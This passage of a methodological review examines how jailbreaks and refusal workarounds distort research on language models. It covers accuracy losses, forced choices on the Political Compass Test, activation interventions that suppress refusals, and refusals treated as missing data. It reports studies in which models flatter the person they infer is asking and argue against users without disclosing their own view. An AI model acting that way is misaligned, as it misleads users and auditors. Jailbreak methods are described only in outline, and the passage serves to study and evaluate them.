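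The limits soon become useless when there are fewer answers. If the workaround had yielded only 100 answers, 70 of them right, the model's normal accuracy on those 100 questions could be anything from 40% to 100%, and the workaround might even have improved it. Some real results have this problem. One method in Nikolić and colleagues' tests got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, on which the model normally scored 79%. Its normal accuracy on the answered questions could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. Anyone who can run the model without its restriction can solve this by measuring normal accuracy on exactly the questions that the restricted model answered.

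Another version of the measure divides correct answers by all the questions asked, so that a refusal counts as a mistake. In the example, accuracy falls to 42% and the loss rises to 55.3%, more than twice the tax, although the model's responses are the same. That figure is useful to someone who needs all 1,000 answers. It is less useful for judging how far to trust the 600 answers the model gave, and readers can't compare it with a tax calculated the first way.

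Results also depend on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a method with a 1% chance of getting an answer on each try has about a 60% chance of getting at least one in 90 independent tries (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). An answer rate therefore means little unless the study reports the number of tries per question. If the researcher also kept the best of several answers, the accuracy figure describes those selected answers rather than typical ones.

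### How much accuracy is lost

Of the eight jailbreak methods that Nikolić and colleagues tested, some barely reduced accuracy, while the worst removed 92% of normal accuracy in maths. A model that usually gets 94% of the problems right would get fewer than 8% right after a loss of that size. The best methods kept nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the restriction can't have destroyed its ability to do the problems, and the losses under the other methods came from the way they obtained the answers.

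On problems that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused on its own, the loss of accuracy was smaller but still reached 26%. Some methods got answers to more than 99% of these problems, so a researcher who looked only at refusals would have thought the restriction was gone.

The tests showed no clear link between answer rate and accuracy. Methods that got answers about equally often could differ greatly in how many of those answers were right. The year before, Souly and colleagues had tried 37 methods on a model already trained not to refuse, and also on harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Refusals played no part in either case, so any fall in quality had to come from the method. The methods that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers. The two studies used different methods and different measures of quality, which may explain why only one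 of them found a trend. Neither study gives researchers a reason to treat a high answer rate as a sign of good answers.

Larger models did no better in Nikolić and colleagues' tests, where a Llama with 405 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as one with 8 billion. Accuracy also did not consistently fall more on harder maths problems than on easy ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy as a share of all the questions asked, and found an average relative loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting. The loss for one model and method is therefore a poor guide to the loss for any other combination, so researchers who need to know it have to measure it for the combination they use.

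Harmless questions are also only stand-ins for the forbidden ones. If a model adds errors to its answers only when a request is truly harmful, a test with school maths will underestimate the loss of accuracy. Questions that models really restrict rarely come with an answer key, but in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) assembled 90 questions on political subjects that Chinese models censor. None of the techniques they tried fully removed the false answers.

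### Opinions, stories and judgements

Much of the research that runs into refusals involves requests with no correct answer. A political scientist may want a model's view of a party, or a scholar of propaganda may want a sample speech. The jailbreak tax can't be calculated for these requests because there is no normal accuracy to compare against.

If a model still answers factual questions correctly under a workaround, that doesn't show that its opinions are unchanged. The answer to a maths problem is the same however the question is worded, so a model that can still do the maths will still give that answer. But a model's opinions can change without any loss of ability, so a rewording could make them harsher and leave every sum correct. Testing whether workarounds do change opinions requires experiments that compare the views a model gives under different wordings.

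A factual test can help a researcher reject a workaround, but a pass is not enough to justify using it. If a workaround makes a model fail at school arithmetic it can normally do easily, there is little reason to trust the same workaround to preserve a careful political argument.

Judgements, such as whether a post is hostile, fall somewhere in between. Researchers have no proof to check them against, but they can compare the model's labels with those of people. A high score can still hide a serious error. Suppose a study has 500 posts from supporters of each of two parties, and 20% of each group's posts are hostile. A model prompted with a workaround labels all 1,000 posts and makes 50 mistakes, all of them harmless posts from the second party that it marks as hostile. Its accuracy is 95%, but the study reports 20% hostility in one party and 30% in the other, a difference that doesn't exist.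 If the model also makes 50 mistakes without the workaround, but spreads them evenly between the parties, then the jailbreak tax is zero even though the workaround has produced a false finding.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) suggests that errors of this kind are common even in ordinary labelling. The study used more than 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses. The risk that a model's labels would lead to a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and the framing of an issue. The risk remained even with high accuracy or careful prompting. The study was not about workarounds, but ideology and framing are close to what many researchers ask restricted models about. A workaround also adds another choice of wording that can shift the labels.

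For stories, some of the older checks are still useful. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that evaluators overestimate success partly because responses drift from what the user asked for, and a reader can often detect that without an answer key. Claude's quarrelling queen in the villain study is an example. The passage might still have scored well for specific and convincing prose, since a vivid quarrel can be both. It is harder to check a passage that contains some scheming but less than the model would have written without its restriction. The comparison would require a version of the same model without the restriction, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models.

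## Does a workaround reveal the model's answer or change it?

A political scientist asks a model whether the rich pay too much tax and gets a paragraph for each side. After some rewording, the model's answer favors one side, and the political scientist records it as the model's view. Researchers disagree about how much this record shows. Some think the model learned an opinion from its training text, later training taught it not to express that opinion, and the new wording got around the later training. Others think the new wording partly produced the answer.

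If a workaround reveals an opinion that the restrictions were hiding, different workarounds should produce the same opinion, and small changes in phrasing shouldn't matter. If the wording helps to produce the answer, the answer should vary with the wording.

### Forcing a choice on the Political Compass Test

Much of the evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, but there is no neutral option. The site turns their answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to 10.

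Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four options. Such a prompt is a mild workaround when the model would otherwise decline to choose. One study described this as giving the model "freedom to manifest its inherent biases", which assumes that the prompt reveals biases the model already has.

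Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models from 2023 without telling them to choose an answer. Three versions of GPT and Zephyr, a small open-weight model, never gave a valid answer, and a fourth version of GPT gave one. The three Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions, and two Mistral models did so for 75.8% and 71.0%.

The team then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, but 63 went on to argue both sides and 22 argued one. Only 6 were refusals in the strict sense. A forced-choice prompt therefore mostly overrode balanced answers, and Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, we can't draw conclusions about the model from that side. A defender of the mask view could reply that the disclaimer is the mask, since developers train models to disclaim opinions, but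 this argument works only if the forced answers are stable.

The models' responses were not very stable. The team tried four forcing instructions, ranging from a plain request for only the label to a made-up claim that harm would follow if the model did not choose. Both versions of GPT-4 ignored nearly all of them, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned harm, and one Mistral model obeyed every time. A study that applies one forcing prompt to several models therefore partly compares how they react to pressure.

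Next the team kept the forcing instruction fixed and varied only the opening question, using ten wordings with the same meaning. They tested the two most compliant models and set both to always give their most likely answer, so any change came from the wording. Depending on the wording, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". For each model, the two most distant overall results were further apart than where the test placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

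In the last experiment, the models were told to take a clear stance and give their opinion in free text, for example as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way. Separate hidden opinions would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern. It looks more like a tendency to agree in multiple choice and disagree in free text, which a researcher who saw only one format would mistake for a political view.

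However, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass under all ten multiple-choice wordings. The mask view could be right about a model's general lean even if it is wrong about single answers.

### Newer models

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reused the ten wordings on four newer open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Wording still strongly affected the economic score, but its effect on the social score was less consistent. Most of the settings that control how the model picks its words barely mattered.

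Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a much larger design in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 sampled combinations of wording, language, answer format and other features. Language, instruction wording, answer format and asking the model to reason in free text before it chose all affected the scores. Switching language often shifted a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

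Debevc and colleagues also measured how often individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction that earlier studies had reported. A model that ignored the propositions would score 50%. On the economic questions, Gemma 3 scored 50% with 1 billion parameters and 71% with 27 billion. The larger model did lean in that direction, although nearly three in ten of its answers pointed the other way. The smallest model landed near the centre of the compass because its answers had no consistent direction, so a study that forced it to choose and plotted only the overall result would have reported it as a moderate.

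The same study offers a partial explanation for the contradictions of 2024. When a model must always give its most likely answer, a small change in the prompt can switch its choice between two options that are almost equally likely. Röttger and colleagues used that setting, so some of their 14 and 23 reversals may have been near-ties. That would make the models look less erratic, but it wouldn't support the mask view, because a near-tie doesn't show that the model holds a hidden conviction.

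Leading commercial models' answers to political questions can change with who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. Adding one sentence in which the person asking identified as a conservative Republican cut that share to between 14% and 43%, while identifying as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%.

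Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the default prompt already implies that a left-leaning person is asking. When they asked the models which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time under the default prompt. In a separate test, the models nearly always described the person as a researcher, pollster or academic. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, even a plain prompt supplies some context, so there is no neutral baseline to compare a workaround with. They also see a sign of accommodation in the fact that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the Republican. This evidence is weaker, because there were only six models and some correlation would appear anyway, since both quantities include the default score.

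Many workarounds tell the model who is asking and why, so this experiment is relevant to them. When the user claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share of Democratic answers stayed within five percentage points of the default. An honest statement of purpose may distort answers only slightly on questions like these, but a prompt that gives the user a political identity can reverse the finding.

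*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus refused a forced choice in 74 of 720 attempts (10.3%) through the API. One reason it gave was that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. When the researchers added a system prompt like those developers write for AI agents, Opus made the choice, but its pattern of answers also changed. The pattern also changed for Claude Sonnet, which had never refused.

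Researchers still disagree about how much forcing a choice distorts models' answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models reply that they had no preference or that it depended, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time when asked to state a preference. A forced choice would have turned all of those replies into preferences. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found less distortion. In its tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely changed the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and the models that still chose a side answered much as they had when forced. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier studies that disagree about whether forced formats weaken or exaggerate the patterns they measure. The results may depend on the subject. An average over many questions can also stay stable while models make up their answers to the few contested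 ones.

The main finding of 2024 therefore still holds for newer models, although larger ones lean more consistently. These studies report scores and shares, not counts of reversed answers, so they don't show whether a current model would contradict itself on fewer than 23 of the 62 propositions.

### The best evidence for a mask

A forced choice isn't entirely arbitrary if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They made each model choose a side six times per question and treated the side it favoured as its position. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user who leaned towards one side asked for help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's position, 46% of the replies gave one-sided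 criticism of the user's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of all the replies that argued against the user, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view.

Pradhan and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether each of the three open-weight models agreed with the user's position. On public policy, one of them, Ministral, followed the user's lean almost perfectly, so its replies did not reveal its own position. The probe still identified that position with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When the team pushed the internal activity away from the model's own side, two of the three models reversed their advice, while a random push of the same strength had almost no effect.

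Pradhan and colleagues' findings support the idea that a model can have a position that its replies conceal, but they don't show that a workaround reveals that position. The researchers define the position as what the model picks in their forced-choice test. They also used only one English wording for each type of request, so they don't know how much their results would change if the requests were paraphrased.

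Models that withhold a verdict equally often can also differ greatly in what they are withholding. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight model Muse Glimmer both withheld a verdict in about 88% of their replies. Under the forced choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. A workaround that makes both models sound decided would therefore uncover existing positions in Muse but mostly create new ones in Sonnet.

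Asking for a speech and assigning a role are the worst workarounds for finding a model's position. When Pradhan and colleagues told the six models which side to argue, they all argued it at nearly full strength, averaging 3.87 out of 4 for following the request and showing almost no trace of their own side. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 invented people. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each gave answers covering 14% to 35% of the compass, while those with 70 billion or more covered up to 49%. Larger models have a steadier lean of their own but can also play a wider range of roles.

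A researcher also cannot easily subtract the effect of the role, because it is not consistent. Role descriptions with a right-wing authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction, but those with a left-libertarian label moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics.

### Silenced biases

In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) accept that refusals hide a model's preferences but doubt that prompts can reveal them. They study "silenced biases", the preferences between social groups that a model would express if it answered a question it refuses. A benchmark that counts refusals as fair answers will miss these biases.

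In one experiment, researchers ran the same automated jailbreak method twice on the same training examples and got two different workarounds. Both overcame refusals about equally often, but they produced clearly different patterns of bias across social groups. If both had simply exposed biases already in the model, the patterns should have matched, so at least one pattern must have come partly from the workaround. The method adds computer-generated text to the question, which is an extreme kind of rewording, so milder workarounds may distort answers less.

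Himelstein and colleagues instead made refusal less likely by changing the internal activity of open-weight models as they ran. They built a benchmark of 4,800 questions, each asking which of ten groups is most likely to fit a description. The descriptions are flattering ("a promotable employee"), damning ("a healthcare scammer") or neutral ("a person who drinks water"). The intervention raised the share of questions that got a valid answer from 19.63% to 100% for one Llama 2 model and from 12.85% to 94.33% for Qwen 14B. After the intervention, Qwen 14B disproportionately picked Muslims as likely terrorists. The shares are generous because a question counted as answered if any of the repeated attempts produced a valid answer.

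The intervention could have distorted the answers as the jailbreaks did, so the team ran a stability check on Llama 3.1 8B using BBQ, an established benchmark of social bias. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't give enough information to decide, and the model can say so. The intervention lowered the share of such replies only from 73% to 69%, and the bias scores changed little. The score for physical appearance, for example, went from 15.51 to 15.13. When the team removed the option to decline, the unaltered model still declined 69% of the time, while the altered model declined 37% of the time and its answers showed more extreme bias.

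Himelstein and colleagues conclude that the intervention doesn't change ordinary bias scores and exposes deeper biases once the model can no longer decline. Their figures aren't enough to establish this. In the first test, the intervention produced few new answers, so those answers could have little effect on the scores. The result is good evidence that the intervention doesn't alter answers the model was already giving, but weak evidence about answers that appear only because of the intervention.

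The second test did produce many new answers, but there is nothing to compare them with. The stronger bias could mean that the model had been withholding biased answers. It could also mean that the intervention damaged the model's ability to recognise that a question has no answer, because a model that must then name someone may fall back on a stereotype. "Cannot tell" was the correct reply to these questions, so an altered model that gives it less often has become less accurate.

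The choice of model weakens the check further. Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.25% of the questions in the new benchmark without any intervention, more than any of the other nine models, so it had the fewest refusals to suppress. A check on Qwen 14B, which refused most of the questions, would have been more informative.

The team also repeated the intervention with ten variants built from different samples of prompts. The results were similar across variants, while those from the jailbreak runs varied. This rules out chance variation between variants, but the intervention could still distort the model's answers in the same way each time.

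The team also gave Llama 2 7B question-and-answer pairs without the intervention. Some pairs contained the group the model preferred under the intervention, others contained a group it did not favour, and the model's internal activity separated the two sets. This result comes closest to showing that the bias existed before the intervention. But the sets also contain different words, and the separation was greatest in the first layer, where a model has barely begun to process the text. The separation may therefore partly reflect the groups' names rather than any judgement about them.

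A model that must choose one of ten groups also cannot indicate that it has no preference. Himelstein and colleagues define fairness as picking each group equally often, but a model without any prejudice could still favour the group with the most common name. Qwen 14B's tendency to pick Muslims as terrorists matches a stereotype so closely that word frequency is an unlikely explanation, but word frequency is a more serious concern for the benchmark's overall scores. The work gives good reason to distrust biases found with a single jailbreak, and suggestive evidence that some refusals conceal biases the model already had.

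### What ordinary wording adds

The problem may lie with technical tricks, and ordinary questions may work better. In autumn 2023 Penn State University held the Bias-a-thon, a contest offering up to $1,000 for prompts that drew biased answers from AI tools. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025) analysed the 75 entries from 52 people and interviewed nine of the entrants. Penn State's own account, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, describes the entries as closer to how real people use AI than jailbreaks made of computed strings of characters.

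One contestant asked ChatGPT for ten love stories, and none was about a gay couple. The request doesn't mention sexuality, offer options or pressure the model, so the pattern is hard to blame on the prompt. Another contestant asked an image generator for images of academics winning awards at a computer science conference and got only men.

Other entries worked much more like a forced choice. One contestant described a 20-year-old and a 67-year-old candidate for a data analysis job and demanded a single pick, so that the model could not list pros and cons. Entrants also had the model play a role, invented scenarios, fed it false information or claimed a research purpose. Guo and colleagues note that experts who write jailbreaks use the same techniques. A prompt written in everyday language is not necessarily neutral. Unlike most chatbot users, the entrants were looking for bias and knew that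 a prize depended on finding it.

Guo and colleagues retested 66 of the entries on nine models and counted 53 (80.3%) as reproducible, but their rule was lenient. They kept the wording of 31 entries, which asked for a text such as a story, and had a model judge whether the result was biased. An entry passed if any of the nine models produced even one biased text. They rewrote the other 35 as a game with two options in which any other reply loses. For these they calculated

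polarisation = |share of runs choosing option 1 − share choosing option 2|,

and an entry passed if the figure exceeded 0.4 on any one model. With 20 runs, that takes at least 15 choices for the same option. A model that tossed a coin would get there about 4% of the time, and at least one of nine such models would do so about 32% of the time. Real models don't toss coins, but a rule that random answers could pass so often can't show that a bias is systematic.

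The rewriting matters more for whether a workaround reveals the model's answer or changes it. Over half of the retested entries no longer had their ordinary wording, so their results show how models respond to the game. Penn State says the reproducible prompts produced similar responses across models, but a prompt had to succeed on only one model to count as reproducible. Its headline also claims that lay prompts work as well as technical ones, but the study compared the two groups' strategies and did not test their prompts against each other.

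Unlike jailbreaks, the contest still helps identify new biases to study, because ordinary users are good at thinking of where to look. According to Penn State, the winning entry found that models judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne, a bias the organisers had not seen in earlier work. To find out how common a bias is, researchers then have to ask the model many times, in the way people normally ask, without demanding a choice.

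### Can say, tends to say, would say

A study might claim that a model can produce an output, that it tends to produce it, or that it would produce it if unrestricted. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these claims, since evidence that would establish one can provide almost no support for another.

One genuine output, obtained by any workaround, is enough to show that a model *can* say something. The researcher has to record the exact prompt, the model's version and its settings, and check that the prompt didn't supply the content. The lenient rule in the Penn State study suits this claim. But the claim is weak, because all six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side of nearly any question, so it does little to distinguish models on politics. It matters more when a single output could do damage, as with instructions for a weapon.

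A claim that a model *tends* to say something is about how often it says it in a given setting. The researcher has to state that setting, sample prompts from it, repeat them, vary the wording, and count refusals and neutral answers as results. Röttger and colleagues advise limiting such claims to a specific setting, such as how a model writes opinion pieces in English, because answers in none of the settings they tried predicted answers in the others. Answers obtained by a workaround show only what the model tends to say under that workaround, unless real users prompt it in the same way.

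Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, show what meeting this standard involves. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and had nine models respond to each by answering five multiple-choice questions, replying to the politician and commenting on the post. They counted a stance in the multiple-choice answers only if at least four of the five agreed and none took the opposite side. They then dropped a post if the reply or the comment contradicted that stance, or if no two of the three methods agreed. Of the remaining posts, most models still supported those from Ukrainian parties and opposed those from Russia's ruling party.

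That is much better evidence of a tendency than one forced answer, though it describes only the posts on which a model was consistent. The separate model that classified the free-text responses also made mistakes. Human readers found that it had classified 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly.

A claim about what a model *would* say if unrestricted describes a model that may not exist, so it needs the most evidence. The best evidence comes from putting the same questions to a version of the model that never had the restriction. Without one, a researcher can take several unrelated methods of removing the restriction, check that each leaves unchanged the answers the model already gives plainly, and then see whether the methods produce the same answers to the restricted questions. Agreement between two similar workarounds is weak evidence, because both may distort the answers in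 the same way. The results of Himelstein and colleagues provide partial support, since their variants agreed, but all the variants came from one type of intervention.

Even a version of the model without the restriction may not show what the original would have answered. Kamal and colleagues further trained their four models on eight sets of text, four political and four neutral. The neutral text shifted the models' political scores about as often as the political text did. Training a refusal out of a model may therefore accidentally change its politics, whatever the training text is about.

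Studying the model as it was before chat training doesn't avoid the problem either. Röttger and colleagues cite the view that such a model resembles an actor who can play many characters more than a person with opinions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) argues that even finished models have a distribution of political answers rather than a single position. If so, removing the restriction would widen or shift the distribution, and a study would have to report how often each answer came up and under which prompts.

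## How do refusals and workarounds bias the sample of outputs?

Even if a workaround did not change any of the model's answers, a study could still reach the wrong conclusion, because it has answers only for the prompts the model responded to, and those may differ from the prompts it refused. Survey researchers have faced the same problem for decades because some people do not respond, and much of what they have learned applies to language models.

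### How dropped refusals change an average

Many studies delete refusals before calculating anything. Suppose a model receives n prompts, answers r of them and refuses m, so that n = r + m. Each answer gets a score, for example 1 if it is hostile and 0 if it isn't. For a refused prompt, the score is the one an answer would have received. The average over all prompts is

mean of all = (r/n) × (mean among answered) + (m/n) × (mean among refused).

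A study that deletes refusals reports only the mean among answered. Subtracting the mean of all from that figure, and using the fact that 1 − r/n = m/n, gives the error:

bias = (share refused) × (mean among answered − mean among refused).

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive the same formula for surveys and apply it to spending on clothing. Suppose the people who respond spend $201 a quarter on average. If the 5% of the sample who don't respond spend $228, the survey's average is too low by $1.35. If they spend $501, it is too low by $15. With 40% missing, the errors are $10.80 and $120, so a survey that loses 40% of its sample can be more accurate than one that loses 5%.

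So the refusal rate alone is a poor guide to the bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias in surveys. In the Maryland study, refusals seem to have barely affected the list of themes, perhaps because the answered and refused passages had similar themes. Groves and Couper point out that counts, like any total of values that can't be negative, always come out too low when they leave out nonrespondents.

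When each answer is scored yes or no, leaving out refusals can shift the overall percentage by no more than the share refused. Researchers can therefore safely ignore refusals when they are rare enough. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, collected 3,600 answers to open-ended questions in nine languages from each of four models. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions, so leaving out its refusals could shift a percentage by at most 0.06 points. However, the refusal rate can be higher within a subset of the questions. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall but 2% of those in Zulu.

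A study also has to measure the share refused in the same unit it averages. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire 15 times and refused 37 of the 1,500 items, or 2.5%. The study discarded any questionnaire that lacked valid answers to at least 14 of the 16 items for each trait. Only 10 questionnaires met this rule, so refusals on 2.5% of the items removed a third of the questionnaires.

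Researchers can count the refusals, but they don't know the mean for the refused passages. If they are using the model to code passages, they can have people code some of the ones it refused. This sample can be small when the bias is severe. Groves and Couper calculated that detecting the $120 error would take only seven nonrespondents, while detecting the $1.35 error would take 20,408. If researchers are studying what the model would have said, they have no independent source to check and have to make assumptions about why the answers are missing.

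### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians usually classify missing data by a scheme Rubin published in 1976. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it using a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, the lost measurements are missing completely at random, because the failure doesn't depend on the objects. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, the measurements are missing at random, provided that someone recorded the surface and that failures on each surface don't depend on weight. If the scale fails more often with heavy objects, the measurements are missing not at random, and the average of the rest is too low.

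Answers from a language model can go missing in each of these ways. If a network fault interrupts one request in twenty, the lost answers are missing completely at random. If a model refuses half the prompts about one group and a tenth of those about another, but its refusals within each group don't depend on what it would have answered, the answers are missing at random. Each group's average is still right, and the researcher can correct the overall average by giving each group its proper weight. But if the model mostly refuses prompts that would have drawn hostile answers, the answers are missing not at random. Weighting by group can't correct this bias, because the remaining answers within each group are milder than the full set would have been.

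The National Research Council gives a survey example of data missing not at random. People who volunteer are more likely to respond to surveys, so surveys with low response rates overestimate how many Americans volunteer. The same difference appears within demographic groups, so adjusting for age or education doesn't correct the overestimate.

Some missing answers have causes other than refusal. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked five models to invent 1,000 students each and complete a 44-item questionnaire about learning for every student. Between 14% and 35% of the data were missing. In four of the models, the output typically broke off partway through one student and resumed with the next batch of ten, which suggests a limit on output length. Vogelsmeier and colleagues treat these gaps as missing completely at random, since a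 length limit is unrelated to how a student would have answered. That is reasonable, though they also report that answers often drifted from the intended direction towards the end of the questionnaire, where the gaps were most common. Refusals are harder to treat as random because the content of the request causes them.

Why a model refuses also determines whether a comparison between two groups is still valid. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* sets out the rules for when missing data bias a comparison. Suppose a model receives 500 prompts about each of two groups, and would give hostile answers to 20% of the prompts about one and 40% of those about the other. If it refuses prompts only because of the group they name, both percentages stay correct. If it refuses half of the prompts that would get hostile answers, regardless of group, the measured percentages fall to 11.1%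 and 25%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.9. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a hostile answer in one group by the odds in the other, stays at 2.67. If refusals depend on both the group and the hostility of the answer, the odds ratio can also be wrong.

### Which prompts models refuse

Models refuse harmful requests about some groups more often than the same requests about others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 requests for harmful text about an unnamed group, such as an essay against giving its members important jobs, and inserted each of 41 groups into every request. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Across the models, requests about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews drew the most refusals in their categories. Requests about Americans, Canadians,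 the French, Taoists, and men and women in general drew the fewest. The one exception was GPT-4o, whose refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender.

These requests were harmful, so developers presumably want models to refuse all of them. But a researcher who asks for synthetic hate speech to train a detection system would get fewer examples about the groups that models most often refuse to write about, and the detector might then work worst for those groups. A workaround might not fix this. When Khorramrouz and Levy used one to get the refused texts, annotators noticed that some were milder than the texts about other groups.

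Researchers also cannot always correct the imbalance by weighting one characteristic at a time. In GPT-4o, some combinations of a nationality or religion with a transgender identity drew more refusals than the transgender identity alone. Khorramrouz and Levy's rates of partial answers are also much less reliable than their refusal rates. They sorted the responses using keywords and then a language model, and compared the result with human labels on 500 of them. On F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect, the method scored 98.4% for refusals but only about 55% for telling full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer.

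Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied a harmless task, rewriting hateful posts so that they keep their meaning but lose the abuse. Nine models refused between about 3% and 32% of the posts, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures include rewrites to which the model added moral advice. For each subject, the team calculated

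ratio = (subject's share of refusals) / (subject's share of all posts).

A ratio of 1 means models refused posts on the subject about as often as posts in general. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refused 10% of all posts, it would refuse roughly 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex. A language model labeled the posts by subject, and Im and colleagues checked only a subset of its labels by hand.

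In most cases, the refused posts were also more toxic on average than the dataset as a whole. A study of how well models clean up hateful posts would lose many of the worst posts, which are probably the hardest to rewrite, and would make the models look better than they are. Researchers can correct part of this bias because they still have the refused posts. They can compare results among posts of similar toxicity about the same group, then weight those results to match the full dataset. The correction fails if, among these similar posts, refusals still depend on how the rewrite would have turned out. The *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* calls such data missing not at random.

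Refusals can also depend on the identity of the person asking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counted evasive replies, such as a request to "provide the full prompt", as refusals. Most of these evasive replies went to users who had said they were Black. A filter that looks only for standard refusal phrases might leave such replies in the data as ordinary answers.

### What bias measures do with refusals

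Deleting refusals can also hide the bias that a study is looking for. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested this on two sets of 360 responses from three small open-weight models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral. The prompts in both sets were about American or North Korean people who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. For the first set, the researchers asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person or working with them. For the second, they asked what should be done about the person in decisions on housing assistance, work assignments and similar matters.

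Gemma and Mistral refused nothing. In the first set, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76. The gap in percentage points was slightly wider in the second set, even though the ratio was lower. Llama refused so many of the American prompts in that set that the ratio couldn't have exceeded 60/33, or 1.82.

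The team's filter searched for phrases such as "I can't", but it missed 20 of Llama's 91 refusals of North Korean prompts in the second set because they used a curved apostrophe instead of a straight one. Until the team corrected for this, the ratio came out at 1.15 instead of 1.76. A study that used the uncorrected filter would have reported almost equal treatment and scored the 20 missed refusals as normal answers.

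Kashif and colleagues then applied seven measures of bias. Two, Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex, check for words on a list. A third, toxic-bert, is a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four are language models that judge whether a response is biased. The team first scored only the real answers, as most audits would, and several measures already showed more bias against North Koreans. In the first set, the Llama judge flagged answers about them 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. The Mistral judge's ratio was 4.96, but with so few answers it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 16.

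The team then restored the refusals and rescored everything. None of the measures detected the gap in refusals, and most of those that had shown a difference between the groups now showed a smaller one.

| Measure | First set: answers only | First set: with refusals | Second set: answers only | Second set: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
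| HurtLex without the word "can" | – | 0.77 | – | 0.97 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | no answers flagged | no answers flagged |

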